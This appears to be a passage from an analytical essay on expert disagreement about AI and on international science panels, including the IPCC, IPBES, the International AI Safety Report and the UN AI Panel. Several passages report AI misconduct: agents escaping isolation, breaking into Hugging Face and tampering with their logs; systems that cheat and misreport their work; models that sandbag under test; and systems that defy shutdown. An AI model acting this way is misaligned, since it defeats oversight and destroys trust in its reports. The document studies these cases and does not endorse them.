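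Pulver recounts in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties* that in 2025 Donald Trump's administration told federal employees not to take part in the IPCC's next report. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC, the UNFCCC and dozens of other organisations. The United States had been the IPCC's largest funder, so its departure worsened the panel's shortage of money.

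American scientists can still write and review chapters. After the government stopped proposing authors, a group of American universities with observer status proposed them instead. But Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump withdraws U.S. from 66 international organizations and treaties* (2026) that the United States can no longer help guide the assessments.

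US federal agencies insisted on an intergovernmental panel in the 1980s because they did not trust a report that officials had not helped to prepare. Now that the United States has withdrawn, its officials will not approve the next summary, and a future administration could reject it on the same grounds, or could rejoin the panel. The withdrawal seems to have had little to do with the reports' findings, since the White House justified it by saying that the organisations it was leaving no longer served American interests.

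### The biodiversity panel

The same order withdrew the United States from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), as the Mail & Guardian's *Climate leaders condemn US withdrawal from UN frameworks* (2026) reports. Governments founded IPBES in 2012 and modelled it partly on the IPCC. They approve its summaries line by line, as they do the IPCC's.

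IPBES publishes separate assessments on subjects such as pollinators, invasive species or the ways people value nature, instead of repeating the same three reports in every cycle. Most take two to four years. A government with a question about pollinators can therefore get an answer without waiting for a review of the whole field. The first IPBES global assessment appeared in 2019 and the second is due in 2028, a longer gap than the IPCC usually leaves between its full assessments.

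IPBES draws its authors from a wider range of backgrounds than the IPCC does. The IPCC grew out of meteorology and still devotes one of its three working groups to physical science, although economists and other social scientists write much of the rest. IPBES has included the social sciences and humanities from the start, and has formal procedures for drawing on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities. This breadth can make IPBES more legitimate to people who live in the places it assesses. It also makes shared notions of validity harder to reach, because an ecologist's survey and a fishing community's memory of past catches are judged by different standards of evidence.

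## Whether AI experts share enough knowledge to advise governments together

Most people who assess AI trained as computer scientists, so they have more in common than the ecologists and fishing communities who contribute to a biodiversity report. They also agree on much of what today's AI systems can do, but they disagree about how fast the systems will improve, how likely people are to lose control of them, and what governments should do. AI experts as a whole therefore do not meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Several smaller groups come much closer, but they give governments conflicting advice.

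### Causal beliefs that most AI experts accept

Few researchers dispute that AI systems have improved quickly, especially in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from only seconds in 2023. Researchers also broadly accept that more computing power, more data and better algorithms drove the improvement.

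AI experts also agree on many of the ways current systems fail. These systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and developers cannot yet guarantee how a system will behave. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and had meant to isolate them from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Experts have hardly disputed what happened, though they have argued about what it implies for future systems.

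### The pace of progress

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. It asked in what year there would be a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the latest answer as 2042.

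When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. An official could use the same survey to argue that full automation is less than twenty years away or more than seventy.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters and later checks their accuracy, found a similar spread. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced its expert panel, states that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks, and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which AI would remain a useful assistant. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, because the question had asked what share of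 the panel would later choose each description. If the reader is right, the experts expect to disagree in 2030 about how much AI has progressed.

Some of this disagreement is about what AI can already do. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought such a system already existed, while 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample was small, but Cybernews gave every respondent the same definition.

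### Whether AI could speed up its own development

In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues ask whether AI systems that do AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Better systems would do more and better research, which would produce still better systems. This is the most consequential dispute about the pace of AI progress. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

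The paper lists four things that might prevent this. Discoveries may become harder to find, experiments may need more computing power or data than companies have, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps may take a long time however they are done. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more.

They use a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort, to express how the growth of the AI workforce compares with the rising difficulty of discoveries. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the usual version of this model, each doubling of the total research done so far takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the previous doubling. If one doubling takes ten months, the next two take about seven and five months when *r* is 1.5, or about 12 and 15 months when *r* is 0.7.

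Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the evidence on computing power is mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause explosive progress.

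The experts who signed the paper pass Haas's test for fields that use mathematical models, since they agree on which quantities matter and which findings would make an explosion less likely. This is shared knowledge, even though they do not know the outcome. However, people who disagree with a paper seldom sign it. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part. LeCun has long argued that systems like today's will not reach human-level intelligence.

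### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts also asked researchers for the probability that advances in AI would cause “human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species”. In the latest survey, the average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

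Experts' individual estimates vary widely around these averages. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers from 2023 and found that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. He then put the same question to 241 AI models. Their estimates clustered around 10 per cent, with nine in ten between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks these estimates probably reflect published surveys and other human writing. An official who asks a chatbot what experts think may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

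The AI Impacts question has no deadline, and it combines extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. According to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, FRI instead asked about a disaster caused by AI that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population.

Public estimates by prominent individuals are just as hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about a 50 per cent chance that “we all die” because of AI systems smarter than humans, but the quoted statement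 sets no date. Because these figures cover different periods and assume different conditions, their average would not be a meaningful estimate of the risk.

The samples also have gaps. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 per cent responded. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it, and most groups in the 2023 survey responded at similar rates. But the latest survey probably underrepresents the leading companies, whose researchers now publish less at those venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe, and two people were from Africa.

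Researchers agree more when the question is less precise. In the Cybernews survey, 64 per cent of researchers thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. Nearly half of all respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These views are compatible and would support a joint statement that the danger deserves attention, but not an estimate of its size.

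### Effects on work

Economists also disagree about how AI affects jobs, although they have better data on employment than anyone has on extinction. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of young American workers had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The studies covered different countries and groups of workers, so both may be right. Employers are still learning how to use AI, and neither study can show how a much more capable system would affect jobs.

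### Three schools with different aims

Experts who agree about how AI works can still want different things from governments. Three schools of thought have been especially prominent in policy debates, though many researchers belong to none of them.

Researchers who focus on catastrophic risk want above all to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They think the most serious danger comes from systems whose capabilities grow faster than people's ability to direct them. Chan and colleagues propose policies that fit this view, such as placing auditors inside AI companies and considering limits on how fast capabilities can rise.

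A second school studies harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In a well-known 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, but the sex of lighter-skinned men no more than 0.8 per cent of the time. Researchers in this school tend to blame decisions by companies and the people who run them, and they want laws that protect those affected. Some think talk of extinction distracts governments from this work and flatters the companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are.

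Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They accept that AI can cause accidents and that people can misuse it, and they want governments to make society more resilient. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

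Each school has something like shared principled beliefs and a common policy enterprise. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues this about the first school. It describes an "AI safety epistemic community" that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and out of research on threats to human survival. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the community together, and its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations. It resembles the community that Haas described, whose members also tended to take posts from which they could influence decisions.

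Ahmed and her colleagues criticize the community because they think its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce each other. Other researchers object to treating AI safety as a single community. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed hundreds of papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much safety research deals with practical problems in current systems, such as making them resistant to deliberate attacks. Both findings can be true if the network that Ahmed studied is only one part of a larger field. A government that appoints "AI safety experts" might therefore get members of this network, engineers who have never had contact with it, or both.

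Some members do change their minds, as Haas would require. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a “meaningful risk” of irreversible loss of control “in the very near term”, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano changed his forecast, but he was still trying to prevent a catastrophe. Cases in which evidence led someone to move from one school to another are harder to find.

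Researchers outside the three schools are divided about policy too. Playtech reports that nearly 40 per cent of respondents to the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping this development. He may be describing the same survey and combining those who wanted to slow development with those who wanted to stop it, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

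### Why test results do not settle disagreements

Experts who share notions of validity can disagree about a result and still know what evidence would settle it. AI researchers often lack shared standards for evaluations, the tests they use to judge what a system can do. A score depends on the time, computing power and software the tester allows. The test questions may have been in the system's training data, and the system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

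Measured AI performance also depends on what counts as success. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that February. METR gave the model 18 tasks from real software projects, and it passed the projects' automated tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers reviewed the successful attempts as a project's maintainers would and found none ready to use. The code often lacked proper documentation or tests of its own.

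Newer models are far better at programming, but the problem remains. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study which found that project maintainers would reject many solutions that pass a well-known programming benchmark. Both ways of scoring are valid. Automated tests are more useful to a government that wants to know whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack, since an attacker does not need good documentation. Human review is more relevant to whether the model can replace a software engineer.

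Experts also lack a standard for deciding what an event is evidence of. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that FRI's forecasters disagreed about when governments would restrict dangerous models before their release. Anthropic had voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took this as evidence that models had become dangerous enough to justify them. Those who expected later restrictions argued that governments would have less need to act if companies restrained themselves.

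Experts and governments have not agreed on a threshold for when an AI system is dangerous, as they have for how much plutonium should concern nuclear inspectors. Two teams of AI evaluators can therefore run the same test, get the same score and disagree about whether the system is dangerous.

### What follows from company control of the evidence

Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI is held by the companies that develop it. They use new systems internally before releasing them, so the first people to observe them are mostly employees. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Outsiders cannot check this figure without access to the company's records. To estimate *r* more accurately, researchers would need to know how companies divide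 their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues note that companies that publish such measurements do so incompletely, and that mandatory reporting either does not cover internal use well or does not specify what to report.

Secrecy of this kind weakens a community's claim to shared knowledge, because members have to take one another's word for important facts. General Groves's forecast of a long American atomic monopoly went largely unchallenged because few people could check it. An AI company's published measurements, like Iraq's declarations of its sites before 1991, may be entirely accurate and still leave out what an outsider most needs to know.

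Company employees are more prominent in public warnings than in the surveys. Nine of the 272 experts surveyed on AI risk worked for a leading AI company. The paper on an intelligence explosion has 22 authors, four of whom list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft among their affiliations, although they signed it in a personal capacity. Christiano issued his warning as he announced that he was joining a safety team at OpenAI's non-profit.

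Employment does not show which way an expert is biased. An employee's warning may lead to rules that cost the employer money, as when scientists at chemical companies confirmed the danger to the ozone layer. It may also help the employer, by making its product seem extraordinarily powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Outsiders could judge these warnings better if they could see the same data. Until then, a panel will have to either exclude company scientists, who are some of the best-informed people, or rely on claims it cannot verify.

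### How AI differs from nuclear technology and climate change

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect, involves more private organisations and develops less predictably, and that people disagree more about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

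| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the source | Governments | Millions of firms and households | A few leading companies, with others months behind |
| Speed of change | Years between major advances | Decades | Months between leading models |
| What outsiders can verify | Mines and large plants | Temperatures and most fuel use | Large data centres, but much less about what runs in them |
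| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | Gradual, with long records | Security incidents and harm to individuals, but no global catastrophe |
| Commercial value | Small at first | Much of the world's energy economy | Already large, across many industries |

Private development makes international ownership of the kind proposed in 1946 much harder, because companies would have to give up businesses they have already built. The ozone treaty offers a more useful lesson. Its technology panel included people from industry, who knew whether substitutes for CFCs would work. But DuPont could earn money from replacing CFCs, and AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell if governments restrict their most capable systems. Governments should therefore not expect AI companies to support regulation for the reason DuPont did.

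The speed of AI makes the climate panel's schedule a poor model. An assessment that takes five to eight years would describe systems that nobody uses any more. As the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns, it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. If progress became ten times as fast, even an annual report could miss as much progress as now happens in ten years. Governments can still set dates for reviewing the evidence and make limits easy to tighten, as in the ozone treaty. They can also have scientists prepare monitoring before an agreement is in sight, as the seismologists did.

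Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which some researchers compare to uranium because only a few companies can make them. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI if it poses serious, widespread risks, needs substantial resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely available, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.

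Inspecting chips, however, raises the same problem that led Oppenheimer and his colleagues to reject inspection, because an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what it is computing. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Letting inspectors measure while governments judge could still work for AI, but only where evaluators have agreed on what to measure.

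Hiroshima and the ozone hole made danger visible to people who understood no physics or chemistry. The attack on Hugging Face may have done something similar for AI. But a researcher worried about extinction can call it an early loss of control, while someone who sees AI as normal technology can call it bad security. Litfin's point about framing therefore applies to AI at least as well as to ozone, and governments may again act before scientists agree on a cause.

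Even if experts agree on the risks of AI, governments will still argue about who should give up profits, jobs or military advantage. Climate policy faces a similar problem, but AI's commercial value makes it more important. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable. Radiation protection suggests that standards spread more easily when a country benefits from adopting them even if others don't. A country might benefit in this way from requiring tests of AI used in its own hospitals.

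### Questions on which experts could make a joint statement now

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, whose scenario *AI 2027* had described machines surpassing humans at almost everything within a few years. Despite their opposing forecasts, they agreed that developers could not yet make AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported more transparency from companies and more government capacity to follow developments in AI. Since people with such different views agreed on this much, a larger panel probably could too, at least if it worded its statements as carefully.

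Experts are most likely to agree about what a named system did in a test, provided they report the conditions and the scoring rule. METR's two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, do not contradict each other. A panel could also establish the facts of an incident if the company gave it the records, and it could list the kinds of failure that developers do not yet know how to prevent.

Experts could also agree on conditional statements. Researchers who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen might accept that it becomes more likely if AI does nearly all AI research, *r* is above 1 and experiments don't need ever more computing power. They could then tell governments which measurements would show whether those conditions hold, and which companies have the data.

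A panel could report the range of expert answers on when human-level AI might arrive, how likely extinction is and how employment might change, along with the exact questions asked and the assumptions behind the main positions. It could not honestly give governments a single date, probability or forecast. Agreement on the risks would not settle whether to slow development, because two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent may still disagree about whether the medical and economic benefits justify taking it.

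## The United Nations AI panel and the International AI Safety Report

Two international groups already write joint statements about AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report, which began as a British initiative, covers the risks of the most capable systems. The UN AI Panel, whose members the General Assembly appoints, covers benefits as well as risks but leaves out military uses. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Governments do not approve either group's text, whereas they negotiate the climate panel's summaries line by line.

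### The report that came out of Bletchley

In November 2023 officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. They backed a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Bengio to lead it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before another summit. In late 2025 the team also published two brief updates, because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

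Bengio works with a group of writers, and the UK's AI Security Institute supplies the support staff. More than 30 governments, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what to change. Reviewers of the 2026 edition also included people from 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could point out mistakes about their companies' systems, which few outsiders can check, but could not remove a finding.

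A government can therefore object to a sentence in the Safety Report but cannot block it. This protects the text from the kind of weakening delegates imposed on the climate report in Madrid, but it also makes the report easier for governments to disown. The United States supported the 2025 edition and declined to back the 2026 one.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers emerging risks from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. Where experts disagree, it describes the competing positions and lists the missing evidence. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. On employment, it reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect lower wages and fewer jobs.

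Presenting slow and fast scenarios is honest, and it stops officials from claiming that scientists agree on a date or a forecast. But a government that wants to wait can quote the slow scenario, and one that wants strict rules can quote the fast one. The report is more useful to officials who have not made up their minds. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session on 20 February at which Bengio discussed the new edition with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and others. Asked what had changed since 2025, he pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that can work on their own for long periods.

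### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

The UN AI Panel has a separate origin. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), who works at the UN's information centre in Washington, the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions and concluded that these discussions needed a common scientific basis. In September 2024 it proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or enforce, though it thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

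Governments accepted the two main proposals the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They then took almost a year to negotiate the details. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts for the panel and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Each year they must write a summary report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They may also publish thematic briefs. The panel and the dialogue may not deal with military AI.

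That exclusion puts one of the main sources of division between governments outside the panel's scope. Guterres has warned that the ability to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a few companies. If the United States or China resists limits on AI because it fears losing a military advantage, the panel has no mandate to assess that fear.

The resolution also left much of the panel's procedure open. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides how to prepare and approve reports, how to handle conflicts of interest and how to reach decisions. The AI panel has no such plenary, and the resolution provides no other way to settle these questions. The 40 experts therefore began work without agreed rules on matters such as what to do when a few of them reject a finding.

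### The dispute over independence

The gaps came from a disagreement about how close governments should be to the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the disagreement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel that governments might use to influence the panel. Negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text.

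The United States had insisted on government involvement in the climate panel, but for the AI panel the richer countries wanted scientists to work without government interference. Oweke took part on one side, and negotiators from the other might explain their motives differently. But his account fits the result, because governments have no say over the panel's text, while developing countries got a vote on its members and a large share of the seats.

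Negotiators agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The panel has no agreed procedure for conflicts of interest, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether these members recuse themselves from passages about their employers.

Governments also distrusted the UN's own agencies, which compete for donors and for responsibility over AI. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and they wanted a wider group of agencies to run the secretariat rather than the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN bodies. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, funded the panel's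 first report. There is no sign that any of them influenced the text, but with so few donors, the panel would be in difficulty if one withdrew.

### The vote of February 2026

According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Guterres chose his 40 candidates from more than 2,600. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The Assembly had created the panel without a vote and could have appointed its members the same way, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. It strongly objected to the panel itself, which it regarded as an overreach by the UN.

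The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). According to the Inquirer, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, regretted that the matter had gone to a vote.

The result shows wide support for having a panel, though 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, and a panel is much easier to support than a rule that costs money. The one important opponent, the United States, is home to most of the leading AI companies. Two American scientists sit on the panel, so it has American expertise even though the American government does not support it.

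| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Choice of experts | Chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' role in the text | Advisers comment, writers decide | None |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects outside the military |
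| Output | Yearly report and occasional updates | Yearly report and thematic briefs |

### The Preliminary Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report for the first Global Dialogue in July. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. On 1 July it published its *Preliminary Report*, which reviews existing research and cites nearly 400 sources. The report relies heavily on figures for trends in what AI can do from METR and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI systems and computing power.

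The members describe the text as a broad consensus and add that nobody has to endorse every point. That disclaimer lets 40 people publish quickly, but readers cannot tell which findings some of them disputed. The panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists, and a government would want to know whether one member or fifteen doubted a particular passage. The panel also left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The climate panel, by comparison, answers tens of thousands of comments before it publishes.

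The main finding is that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. According to one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately perform worse. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

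Much of the *Preliminary Report* concerns inequality between countries, a subject the Safety Report has less room for because its scope is narrower. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most governments cannot test the AI systems their citizens use.

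Language makes this worse, because current systems work well in few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered smallpox as syphilis and intravenous antibiotics as “intravenous insecticides”. A health ministry can act on that finding whatever its view on the risk of human extinction. The panel also reports successes. For example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, which worked because clinics already existed to treat the patients it found.

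The panel is less convincing on employment. It treats the contrast between the American and Danish studies of AI and jobs as evidence that institutions change the technology's effects, although the studies also covered different groups of workers. It is more cautious elsewhere, listing subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on whole economies, the danger that terrorists will use it to make biological weapons, and whether existing rules for AI work.

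### The “evidence dilemma”

Officials need evidence to make good rules, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, a term it takes from the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition it cites at least six times. The two groups share a leader and much of their evidence, so their agreement on this point gives governments weaker support than two independent opinions would.

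The ozone negotiators faced a version of this dilemma in 1987, when they acted before scientists had explained the Antarctic hole. The panel thinks governments can ease the dilemma by paying for better tests, studying the internal workings of AI models and tracking how systems behave after release. These measures would produce evidence sooner, but they don't settle how much evidence a government should wait for. That depends on whether it would rather regulate a harmless product or fail to stop a dangerous one.

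On that choice, some people connected with the panel went beyond its mandate. At the launch, Guterres told governments “do not wait” (UN News, 2026), which he was free to do as a politician. In a statement issued by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa made a value judgement rather than a scientific finding when she said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were “too high”.

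The *Preliminary Report* comes close to giving advice too. It states that action is needed on AI agents, that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN-based platform is one promising option for discussions between governments and AI developers. Many governments would agree, but an American official who already thinks the UN is claiming too much power could quote the last suggestion as proof.

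### The Geneva dialogue of 6–7 July

Governments met in Geneva five days after the report appeared. The UN had published the executive summary in its six official languages but the full report only in English and French, so delegates who worked in the other four had to rely on the summary. Even those who could read the full report had little time to consult their ministries. A schedule this short allows time to brief delegates, but the findings are unlikely to change a government's position.

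The dialogue could not adopt binding rules and apparently did not start negotiations on any. More than four months later, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks.

The dialogue's clearest achievement was attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. A UN trade body had earlier counted 118 countries not engaged in the main discussions of AI governance. The two counts may use different definitions, but the dialogue seems to have reached many of the governments that other AI meetings had left out. These governments are the most likely to depend on the panel, since many have few experts of their own and no settled policy.

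### The brief on the attack on Hugging Face

The panel's next publication was a thematic brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel released it on 21 September, just over two months after the attack, to coincide with the week when world leaders speak at the General Assembly. The climate panel could not have produced anything so quickly. But Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel published this one before the UN had edited it.

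According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers had long thought that people could lose control of AI if a system had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it to. In Bengio's view, all three were present in the attack. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

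The press release accommodates both main expert interpretations of the attack. It calls poor cybersecurity the default explanation and the immediate lesson. It also describes a more serious concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in charge. A researcher who regards AI as normal technology could accept most of this, but would find it harder to endorse the statement that the traditional way of building safeguards is “unravelling”.

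The brief also shows why a standing panel can be useful. The UN panel already had permission to write about new developments, whereas the Bletchley countries would have had to wait for the next Safety Report or ask for a special update. But the panel had no right to question OpenAI or see its records. Unlike the nuclear inspectors, its members can only assess what companies and other investigators have already disclosed.

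### Agreements outside the UN

Governments and companies made the most important decisions of the autumn elsewhere. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. A few days later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no formal means of enforcement.

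Press accounts do not trace either agreement to the UN panel or the Safety Report. The agreements include ideas that appear in the panel's work, such as incident reporting and outside checks on companies, but these ideas are older than the panel. The *Preliminary Report* notes that European Union law will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. The American government had also voted against the panel in February, so the panel would have been an unlikely source for a White House policy.

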